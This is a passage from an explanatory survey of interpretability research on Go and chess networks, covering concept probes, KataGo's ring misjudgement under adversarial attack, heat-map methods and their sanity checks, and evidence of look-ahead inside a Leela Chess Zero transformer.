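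The two networks are ELF OpenGo, which learned by self-play, and a much weaker one that learned to imitate 228,000 games. Each probe's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the probe rates a random position with the term higher than a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The board patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF. The terms averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, with large differences between them:

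| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
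| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

ELF may represent atari despite the low score for the word "atari". The probe has to predict what a reviewer wrote, and reviewers seldom point out an atari that both players can see. They also write about variations that were never played. The word "up" has many uses unrelated to Go.

The high scores also have weaknesses. A probe could predict "fuseki" fairly well just by estimating the number of stones on the board, and pincers and joseki also belong mostly to the early game. Tomlin and colleagues included 60 ordinary words as a control. The Go terms were much easier to predict as a group, but the ordinary word "opponents" reached 0.89 in ELF, probably because it tends to occur alongside certain Go terms. In a second control, the Go terms were significantly harder to predict from an untrained network than from the imitation network, which has the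 same design.

In both networks, the board patterns are easiest to read from the early layers and the reviewers' terms from the later ones. This would make sense if the later layers hold something closer to a judgement of the position, which is what reviewers write about. Largely the same words are easy to read from both networks, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores. Since one network never trained on human games, this similarity suggests that a network can represent what people comment on without imitating them. The similarity could also be partly because some words are easier to predict from any record of the stones.

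### Territory in a network that never saw a score

Wu trained KataGo to output an ownership map, so one of his earlier experiments is better evidence that a network can learn to represent ownership without being trained to predict it. In December 2017, while working on the move predictors, he visualised the activations of a layer that the network averages over the whole board for later use. One of the pictures looked to him like a map of who would own which part of the board.

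This network was trained only to predict the next human move. Its training data included neither the result of the game nor the score, so it was never directly rewarded for estimating territory. But estimating territory helps it predict moves, because players tend to play safely when ahead and take risks when behind. Wu thinks this helps to explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from computing its policy and value in one network, since a policy network already produces most of what a simple value estimate needs.

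The evidence is a picture that one expert recognised, with no measurement of how well the channel matches the final ownership. It would be easy to compare the channel with the finished games. Wu expects a close but imperfect match, because it would be useful for a network to weight each area by how certain it is.

Similarly, he says that strong players care less about how many liberties a group has than about how many moves the opponent would need to capture it. If a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must connect a stone before safely filling the other, capturing the group takes three moves. A researcher looking for a channel that counts liberties may find one whose count differs from the count under the rules of Go but is more useful to a player.

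### A ring of stones that KataGo considers safe

Approximations of this kind can fail badly in unusual positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. The program plays at a beginner's level and loses to amateurs.

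The attacking program's method explains the sudden collapse in the FAR AI game described earlier. It leaves a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a large ring, which the attacking program encloses from outside and captures over the next hundred moves or so. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until just before the capture, often until the move before. A person who has played for a few months might save the ring. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

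Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, without running any search. They prepared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, so that the ring is closed in one position and has a gap in the other. They chose stones that have practically no effect on the score, the best move or the safety of any group, so a correct evaluation should be almost the same for both positions. They then compared the activations of a 40-block network from 2022 across each pair, along with a control pair in which the ring was already broken.

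| Pair | Condition of the ring | Two channels in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed position | Lost | Large difference |
| Position from a real game | Lost | Large difference |
| Position adapted from another game | Safe | Smaller but clear difference |
| Control from the same game | Already broken in both positions | Nothing unusual |

The two channels, labelled M4 and K15 after their place in the plot, change over the whole board instead of only around the ring. Earlier layers show nothing comparable.

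The team also compared the 2022 network with a later version that had trained on positions with rings. The comparison is possible because both versions come from the same training run, so their channels still correspond. The two versions are nearly alike up to about layer 11 and become clearly different somewhere between layers 16 and 22. In layer 26, the training changed the same two channels that opening the ring changed.

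M4 and K15 thus respond to something that depends on the ring, but the mistake may occur elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that differences are already large several layers earlier, so these channels may only be the most affected. Alternatively, they may represent KataGo's estimate of who is winning. Opening the ring drastically changes that estimate in the first two pairs, and a channel that represents it would also change over the whole board. This reading fits the sign of the activations, which depends on whose turn it is, and the fainter difference in the third pair, where KataGo is winning in either case.

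The study compares activations but doesn't patch them, so it identifies a promising place to look for a cause but doesn't establish one. Copying the M4 and K15 activations from the open ring into the closed one would show whether the evaluation changes with them, as Leela Zero's policy did with channel 118.

### Counting the same eye twice

Wu suggested how a convolutional network might count a group's liberties in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion from early 2023. In such a network, information about the far end of a group can reach a stone only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. The network could pass a running total of liberties along the group this way, adding each stone's own liberties at every step.

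In a line or a branching group, this gives the right answer because every message eventually reaches an end. In a ring, a message can come back to where it started, and the liberties it contains are then counted again. If the stones of a ring have four liberties between them, the total is 4 after one trip round the ring and 8 after a second. To avoid this, the network would have to record which stones had already contributed, which takes more of its capacity.

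Training would put little pressure on the network to learn the better method. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but a few layers can process the whole shape at once.

Based on Du's findings, Wu suggested that researchers look at eyes before liberties. Two or more eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts a ring's single eye twice would probably treat the ring as safe. Counting too many liberties would have a less consistent effect, because a group with many liberties can still die. KataGo's input is also evidence for the eye explanation, since it marks groups that have one, two or three liberties. The network therefore receives the correct number when the ring is close to capture, but often still rates it as safe.

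Wu's main evidence is that the error disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside stays surrounded. He saw the same misjudgement in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another replication, MiniGo. One participant objected that KataGo can solve other problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because those problems contain no large ring.

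He was over 70 per cent confident that the idea is broadly right. None of this evidence comes from the network's activations, and he has been open about that. When a forum user in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* asked whether anyone had found such concepts inside the network, he replied, as lightvector, "Definitely it's not proven!" Pelrine is the Go expert on Wang's team who learned the attack from the attacking program's games and used it to beat KataGo unaided.

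### Other designs and more training

Convolutions are not the whole problem, because a transformer is vulnerable too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-layer transformer purely on its own games until it was about as strong as a top professional when given a lot of search. It lost 78 per cent of games to a version of the attacking program that had trained against it. With less search, it also lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original program, which had never trained against a transformer. It misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

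Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

The residual network in the 2025 comparison by Ju and colleagues learned from human games, without self-play, and still lost to the attacking program in 70.44 per cent of 720 games that began with a ring on the board. Self-play is therefore not necessary for the weakness either. Large rings were rare in the training games of all these networks, which is the other half of Wu's explanation.

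The mixed network from the same study lost 23.91 per cent of those games. Its map of who owns the ring was also more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.07 against 2.58 for the residual network. Ownership runs from −1 to +1, so the error is 4 for a ring that the map assigns entirely to the wrong player and 0 for a correct one. If every ring were either entirely wrong or entirely correct, the mixed network would have got about 27 per cent wrong and the residual network about 65 per cent, close to the shares of games they lost.

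The architecture helps, but the attacking program had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the mixed network. Adapting can make a large difference. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games has started from positions with rings, many of which Wu added by hand. Wang and colleagues found that the original attack almost stopped working after a few months of this training. After further training of its own, however, their program won 47 per cent of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits per move.

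Tseng and colleagues found the same with a network from May 2024, which lost 56 per cent of games to a new attacker even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move. They also trained a network and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The network learned to beat every attack it had met, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games against it with the same amount of search. The rings in these attacks differ mainly in their size and in the shape of the stones inside, and these differences matter little to a human. The training seems to teach the networks about particular kinds of ring but not a general way to judge one.

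These results predate KataGo's switch to transformer networks in 2026, and AI Sensei's announcement gives no results for rings. Replaying the old attack wouldn't show whether the new networks handle rings reliably, because earlier networks also learned to stop that attack and still lost to attackers trained against them.

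## Can a heat map show which pieces or stones decided a move?

Wang's team compared KataGo's activations on boards that differed by one or two stones. An importance map also uses small changes to the board, but it usually needs only the program's output. To make one, we delete a piece, run the program again, measure how much the output changes, and put the piece back. After doing this for every piece, we colour each square by the size of the change. The method works on any program that accepts an edited position, even if we can't inspect its internals.

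The heat map depends heavily on which output is compared before and after a piece is deleted. Deleting a queen changes almost every number a chess program produces, even when the queen has nothing to do with the move the program plays.

### Three moves and three missing pieces

Suppose a program gives White's moves A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1 pawns and plays A. We remove three pieces, one at a time:

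| Piece removed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Change in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| White queen | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
| White knight | −2 | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Black pawn | 4 | 3 | 5 | +1 |

Removing the queen leaves A as the best move by the same margin, even though a map based on the change in A's score would colour the queen most strongly. Without the knight, A falls behind B, so the knight is part of the reason for choosing A. Removing the black pawn also changes the choice, but only because C becomes much better, so the pawn explains more about why C doesn't work than about why A does.

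*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced a formula designed to separate these cases. It first converts the scores Q into shares that add up to 1 by dividing e^Q for each move by the sum of e^Q over all moves, just as a policy head turns its raw scores into probabilities.

The first ingredient, specificity, is the fall in A's share when the piece disappears, written Δp. The second, relevance, checks whether the removal also rearranged the other moves. It leaves A out, recomputes the shares of the rest, and takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence D between the new shares and the old ones. The importance S combines the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either ingredient is low:

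K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

| Piece removed | Δp | D | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The queen drops out completely and the knight ranks first. The pawn would have scored 0.59 with no relevance penalty, so it loses less than one might expect. If removing the pawn had made B two pawns better relative to the other moves, instead of making C three pawns better, K would be 0.85 and S would be 0.55. The penalty would be small because B was already the better of the two alternatives.

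The formula also depends on the units of Q. AlphaZero's values run from −1 to +1, which makes the shares nearly flat. If one of 30 legal moves wins and the other 29 lose, the winning move's share is only 20 per cent. Anyone applying the formula to AlphaZero's values would have to scale them up first, and the choice of scale would affect the map.

### Sacrifices, stones and puzzles

In one of Puri's chess positions, White plays Bb6, trapping Black's rook and queen. The move works because a knight on a4 protects the bishop, and Puri's map highlights that knight. White's queen on d1 has no part in the tactic, yet two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, mark it as important. In another position, White gives up the queen with Qxh7. Black's king has to capture, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a bishop guards the escape square g6. Puri's map highlights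 the queen, the rook and the bishop.

In the Go example, which uses MiniGo, Black is trying to save three stones by attacking four white ones. The map highlights those four and the black stones around them, while Greydanus's method colours almost every stone on the board.

Most of the chess maps explain Stockfish 10, which still used a hand-written evaluation and a deep search. They show that the formula can pick out the pieces in a tactic, but we can learn little from them about a self-taught network. An appendix has a few maps for a Leela network, with similar results.

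Puri and colleagues then tested whether the maps help people. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
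| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

If the four conditions came up equally often, each row is based on about 150 answers, so a gap of 16 percentage points is probably not due to chance. The last row is harder to interpret because the paper's text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, while its table shows players doing far worse with them.

The study measures how useful the maps are as hints. Each map explains the move the engine chose, so on a puzzle the engine has solved, a good map highlights pieces that matter to the solution. A map could be a useful hint and still misrepresent how the engine found the move. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, make a similar objection to Puri's other test, in which three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. Agreement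 with the experts shows that a map matches human reasoning, which may differ from the program's.

### Boards that never occur

Every removal map relies on the program's response to an edited board, and some edited boards are unlike anything in its training. The extreme case is a chessboard without a king, which never occurs in a game, so the network's output for it could be almost anything. Puri and colleagues therefore never remove the king, so their maps can't show its importance even when the whole purpose of a move is to attack it.

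Other removals are legal but odd. A missing pawn usually looks like an ordinary capture, but strong players very rarely lose a queen by move five with nothing in return. AlphaZero's input also includes the seven previous positions, so a knight deleted only from the current position disappears without a capture, while deleting it from all eight may leave some recorded moves that no longer make sense.

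Removal also can't show the importance of an empty square, such as one on an open file that a rook needs. Removing pieces one at a time misses those that can replace each other. If two rooks guard the back rank and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so the map leaves both blank. Puri and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits and suggest adding pieces, or removing several at once, as future work.

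*Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* argues that removal methods in general suit chess poorly, because even a small edit can turn a position into a completely different one. The paper also tests GradCAM, which combines the channels of a convolutional layer, weighting each by how strongly the output responds to it. The maps highlighted some important pieces but left others blank, although those pieces almost certainly affected the network's output too.

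### Training a network to manage with fewer pieces

The paper's own method trains a new network to copy the policy of an open chess model while some of the information about the pieces is missing from its input. A second network, the masker, sets the probability that information about each piece type on each square reaches the copy, and the heat map shows these probabilities. If a knight has a probability of 0.9, the copy receives it in about nine passes out of ten. Training penalises both errors in the copied policy and the sum of the probabilities, so the masker learns to hide information the copy doesn't need.

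Unlike removal, this method guarantees that the copy doesn't use the pieces left out of its input. In most of the puzzles shown, the map includes what a player needs to find the solution. In one mate-in-one puzzle, however, the king about to be mated has low importance. The paper suggests that the copy could predict the king's position, because a king and rook often stand together in that corner after castling. When the researchers moved the king to a less likely square, its importance rose considerably. A piece can therefore have a low value because its position is predictable, even if it is essential to the move.

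The guarantee applies only to the copy. The original model still receives every piece and may rely on different ones. In one puzzle the masker nearly hid the bishop that should make the winning move, and the copy appears to have missed the solution.

The masker can also pass on information in a subtler way, because it reads the whole board when choosing which pieces to show. For instance, it could show a harmless pawn only when the enemy king is exposed, and the copy could learn to treat the pawn as a signal. The paper acknowledges that training may obscure information instead of removing it, but argues that ordinary networks probably learn counterintuitive representations too, and that this method at least makes some of them visible.

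### Dividing KataGo's estimate among groups of stones

Go players think in shapes, so a score for each stone leaves out much of what they want to know. In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) mapped which other stones work together with the latest move in ELF OpenGo's value network. To find the region that mattered, they trained smaller networks to imitate the value network from only part of the board, either 13 by 13 or 10 by 10 points. They then traced the move's effect back through the layers to individual stones.

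Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, scored whole groups of stones for KataGo. They measure White's advantage v as the logarithm of the odds that White wins, so 0 is an even game. For two stones a and b, the joint effect is what remains after subtracting their separate effects:

I(a, b) = v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

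If the four values are 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the two stones together add 0.7 more than the sum of what each adds alone. The same alternating sum works for larger sets. Zhou's team also included effects that need only one stone from a set, as when either of two stones could break a ladder.

The number of boards doubles with each extra stone, so the team chose ten stones per position, five of each colour, and left the rest in place. That takes 1,024 runs of the network. Most of the joint effects were close to zero, but it still took 100 to 250 of them to account for a position's value. The team then scored groups of stones that recur in many of these effects, to get something a person could learn from. A group receives a share of every effect that involves all its stones, in proportion to its size. For example, a five-stone effect of 0.5 gives a three-stone group within it 0.3.

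With guidance from professional players, the team marked 50 such groups. Many scores made sense to the professionals. In one game, a group's score fell when White added another stone to it, and the professionals agreed that the move was wasted.

Other scores puzzled the researchers. In one position, a group of four stones scored +1.34, in White's favour, while another group with three of the same stones and a different fourth scored −1.71. In an even game, the first score alone would raise White's chance of winning to 79 per cent, and the second alone would lower it to 15 per cent. In another position, two groups that shared two of their three stones scored +1.00 and −1.15.

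Zhou and colleagues, who include the professionals, hope that shapes like these can teach people something new about Go. The strange scores may also come from the edited boards. Only 252 of the 1,024 boards remove equal numbers of white and black stones, and real games seldom have a large imbalance. The team found that KataGo's estimates level off when one colour has many more stones, which creates spurious effects among large sets. They subtract a learned correction for each degree of imbalance, which makes the large-set effects much weaker, but the team can't tell from this what KataGo would have estimated if it had trained on such boards. A more convincing test would compare KataGo's estimates for natural positions with and without one of the puzzling shapes, to see whether they differ as the score predicts.

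### Maps that survive a scrambled network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when we destroy that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps at each step.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether gradient-based heat maps change when the trained network is replaced with a random one. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the layers, drew almost the same map for a completely random network as for the trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any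 training.

Some maps were hard to judge by eye. In those made with integrated gradients, a bird in the photograph was still recognisable after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer matched the original map. The team saw similar effects in networks trained on shuffled labels.

This mistake is easy to make in chess because removal maps colour only occupied squares. Even a random network would produce a map with a few highlighted pieces, and a strong player could probably invent an explanation for them.

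Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defended the methods that failed. If an image contains a single digit on an empty background, a correct map highlights the digit. A random network's map may highlight it too, but that similarity comes from the task. They built new tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture, such as naming the espresso in a pair of photographs and ignoring the baboon. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct photograph and gave different maps for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map must depend on the network, but they conclude that the test is too weak to show which of two methods is better.

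Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising its image model's weights greatly changes the maps. Huber and colleagues ran the test on five removal-type methods, including Puri's, using agents trained on four Atari games. Greydanus's method, which blurs part of the screen, depended less on the output layer than plain occlusion did, although the two are very similar in theory.

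### Changing the game instead of the picture

A heat map can depend on the network and still mislead its reader. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Maps of trained agents often highlight the area around a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by moving the gap. If the agent recognised gaps in general, the highlight should have moved too. When they mirrored the wall, either alone or with the ball and paddle, the pattern around the gap changed, so the highlight depended partly on the gap's original position.

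In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score display. The team froze the displayed score, made it count down, or replaced it with random numbers. The highlight stayed much the same, but the agent played noticeably worse with some changes than with others. The strength of the colour was therefore weak evidence of how the agent used the score.

Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They recommend treating the maps as "an exploratory tool" for finding ideas to test.

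Board games allow the same kind of test. Rotating a Go board doesn't change the rules, and neither does swapping left and right in chess, provided nobody can still castle. If a map highlights a knight because of its part in an attack, the mirrored position should produce the mirrored map. A large difference would suggest that the explanation is wrong or that the network hasn't learned the idea equally well on both sides.

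### Do the highlighted pieces matter in play?

*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) includes the most direct comparison for an AlphaZero-like program. It uses Breakthrough, a game in which each side has only pawn-like pieces and wins by getting one to the far row. Breakthrough has no king, so removing a piece nearly always leaves a reasonable position. The network has five residual blocks and learned from 630,000 games against itself on a board of five columns and six rows.

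Pálsson and his supervisor Yngvi Björnsson took 10,000 positions and used seven methods to rank the pieces by their effect on the network's value. They removed the highest-ranked piece of the player to move and let the program play the game out, then did the same with the lowest-ranked piece. These are that player's wins from positions that the network had judged about even:

| Method | Wins without the top piece | Wins without the bottom piece |
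|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51% | 51% |
| Plain removal | 31% | 46% |
| LIME | 34% | 55% |
| DeepLIFT | 35% | 45% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36% | 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| Shapley value sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Gradient times input | 49% | 52% |

Plain removal finds a single vital piece best, partly because the test repeats what the method does. Huber and colleagues avoided deletion tests for this reason. Instead, they hid the whole screen and revealed the most important pixels first, to see how quickly the agent's output recovered.

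Plain removal does much worse in Pálsson's other two tests. One removes the least important pieces step by step and tracks how long the player keeps winning. The other checks whether the map gives a high score to the piece that will reach the far row four half-moves later. LIME and Shapley value sampling do best in both tests. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's output on many altered boards, and Shapley value sampling averages a piece's effect as pieces return to an empty board in random order. Both methods can therefore mark two attackers as important when either alone would be enough to win, which plain removal can't do.

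Surprisingly, the bottom-piece column shows that players won more often without the piece that Shapley value sampling ranked last. Pálsson suggests that a spare piece can hurt a player in Breakthrough by affecting who runs out of safe moves first.

All of these tests judge a map by what happens in the game, which is fair only while the network evaluates positions correctly. KataGo can misjudge positions that contain rings of stones. A removal map would brightly colour a stone that closes the ring, even if the stone makes almost no difference to the true result. The map would correctly show the stone's effect on KataGo's evaluation, but a test based on the true result would count the colour as an error.

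## Does the network look ahead, and how does a move take shape layer by layer?

An importance map can show that a rook matters to a knight move without showing why. The network may have computed that the rook gives checkmate two moves later, or it may have learned that a knight move near the enemy king tends to succeed when a rook is close by. Probes detected mate threats in AlphaZero's layers, but those mates are only one move away. It is harder to establish whether a network represents moves further ahead in a single pass, without tree search, and nearly all the evidence comes from one Leela Chess Zero transformer.

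That network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, and it learned to imitate searches guided by an earlier Leela network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a bot using only the policy of a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That makes it weaker than the best human players but far stronger than most amateurs.

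### What an attention map shows

Each layer of this transformer has 24 attention heads, and each head moves information between squares in its own way. For a receiving square i, the head gives every square j a score s and converts the 64 scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of j = e^(s for j) / sum of e^(s) over all 64 squares

The head then takes a list of numbers from each square, multiplies it by that square's weight, adds the results and passes the total to square i. An attention map colours the board by these weights or draws the largest ones as arrows. Suppose square i is g6, h4 has a score of 3 and the other 63 squares have a score of 0. Then h4 gets a weight of 24 per cent and each of the others gets 1.2 per cent, so the map shows a bold arrow from h4 to g6.

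The arrow shows how much weight h4 gets, but not what information the head takes from it. If the numbers in the list from h4 are close to zero, almost nothing arrives. Another head may cancel what does arrive, or later layers may not use it. Each head has 64 × 64 weights, so the network computes about 1.5 million for each position, and some striking arrows will appear whatever the network is doing.

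Many arrows also just reflect the rules of chess. Of the 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues counted 22 whose maps look like knight moves, 27 like bishop moves and 29 like rook moves. An arrow between two squares a knight's jump apart may therefore appear on almost any board. To find out whether a link affects the move, researchers have to cut it and run the rest of the network.

### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

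Strong human players handle many positions without calculating, so the team searched for positions where the network would probably need to look ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. A move here means one player's turn, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

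- a tiny convolutional network with 390,000 parameters gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent
- the large network gave each of them at least 50 per cent
- the tiny network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so the line is close to forced

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 per cent. The filter favours sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection.

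In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the rook's move to h4 should be represented somewhere in its layers while it chooses the knight move.

### Patching single squares

The first test uses activation patching, which Du also used to study ladders in Leela Zero. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made many altered boards by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept an alteration only if it made the large network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. This filter favours details whose importance is easy to miss. In the example, the altered square is h6, on the file where the rook gives mate.

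They then ran the network on the original board but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the change in the winning move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

In the early layers of the example, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, because the inputs differ only there. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, although the rook doesn't reach it until the third move. In the late layers the effect shifts to g6, where the knight lands and where the policy head needs the information.

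Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team took the largest effect in each puzzle among the roughly 60 squares that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. These effects averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

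### Cutting one link

When the team patched whole heads, head 12 of layer 12 stood out. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example).

Setting only this weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. This is far stronger evidence than an arrow on a map. In most puzzles, though, the drop was smaller than 1.5, so information about the third move must often reach the decision by other routes or matter less.

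A related experiment tested whether the network computes what a piece could do from its future square. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the heads that resemble rook moves might carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. The team cut all such links out of the third move's square, except the one back to the square the piece comes from. They used puzzles with longer lines, so that the network still had moves to compute after the third. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other piece types, or the links from a random square, made little difference.

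### Reading off the third move

The third test is a probe built like an attention head. Given the first move's target square, which the policy supplies, it scores every square y as a candidate for the third move's target:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y, and h_first is the list at the first move's target square. U and V are trained tables that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a constant. In the example, the probe compares g6 with each of the 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe then finds the square the piece comes from.

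After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target square in 92 per cent of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random parameters found it in only 15 per cent, so a probe cannot work out most of the answers by itself. Such high accuracy is possible only because of the filter, since there would often be no single third move to predict if Black had several good replies.

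The results are weaker when the reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the special weight in head 12 had less effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. The strongest result therefore applies mainly to sacrifices and exchanges.

### Up to the seventh move, and two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the tests on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is type 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In type 123, all three moves land on different squares.

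For most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's square had a measurable effect on the first move. The effect was strongest for type 11223 and barely visible for type 11233. Patching the square of the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, had a small effect in most types. A probe for that square did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

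Head 12 of layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It is most active when a move and the reply land on the same square and the solver's next move goes elsewhere. This holds whether the pattern occurs at moves one to three or three to five, so the head seems to have learned something more general than a rule for the third move. But it matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while head 17 of the same layer matters more in other puzzles.

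Probes can identify the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no distinct effect in either study. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

Their tests followed one line per puzzle, whereas a search compares several. To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz needed positions where it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and where both moves had a clear continuation. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as we would expect if the network compares the two. The groups he plotted contain between 36 and 111 puzzles, so this evidence is much weaker than the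 evidence for the third move.

### Reading a policy out of every layer

Another way to study the same network is to see which move it would play if it stopped at a middle layer. The basic logit lens, which Du used on Leela Zero, does this by sending that layer's activations straight to the policy head. This method doesn't work directly on this transformer because of where the network normalises its activations.

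Normalisation takes the list of numbers at one square, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Most modern language models normalise only a copy of the list on its way into each block and leave the running total alone, so a middle layer's total needs just one final normalisation before the output stage. Leela's transformer normalises the running total itself, twice in every layer:

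h′ = Norm(αh + attention(h))

h″ = Norm(αh′ + feed-forward(h′))

The feed-forward step processes each square separately, and α is a constant of about 2.34. After layer 5, the activations have yet to pass through 18 normalisations, and the policy head was trained on activations that had passed through all of them.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore let the activations continue to the end, but set the attention and feed-forward outputs of all later layers to zero. They keep the normalisations and their learned scales, but drop the learned offsets because these are also contributions of the later layers. Keeping the offsets instead changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The constant α drops out because multiplying a whole list by 2.34 makes no difference once the list is normalised.

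One could instead train a small decoder for each layer, but such decoders learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide positions where a middle layer's top move differs from the final one.

### From 351 to 2268 Elo

The team had the policies from the input and every layer play one another, always choosing the top move. The games started from 200 openings, with each policy playing both colours. The team fixed the rating scale using another Leela policy network, rated 2292.

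| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes for the next five or six layers, and then more than doubles. The low ratings come mostly from games between weak policies, so they aren't closely comparable to human ratings. But bots playing these policies against other bots on Lichess showed a similar pattern, with ratings rising from 492 at the input to 2237 for the full network in games with longer time limits.

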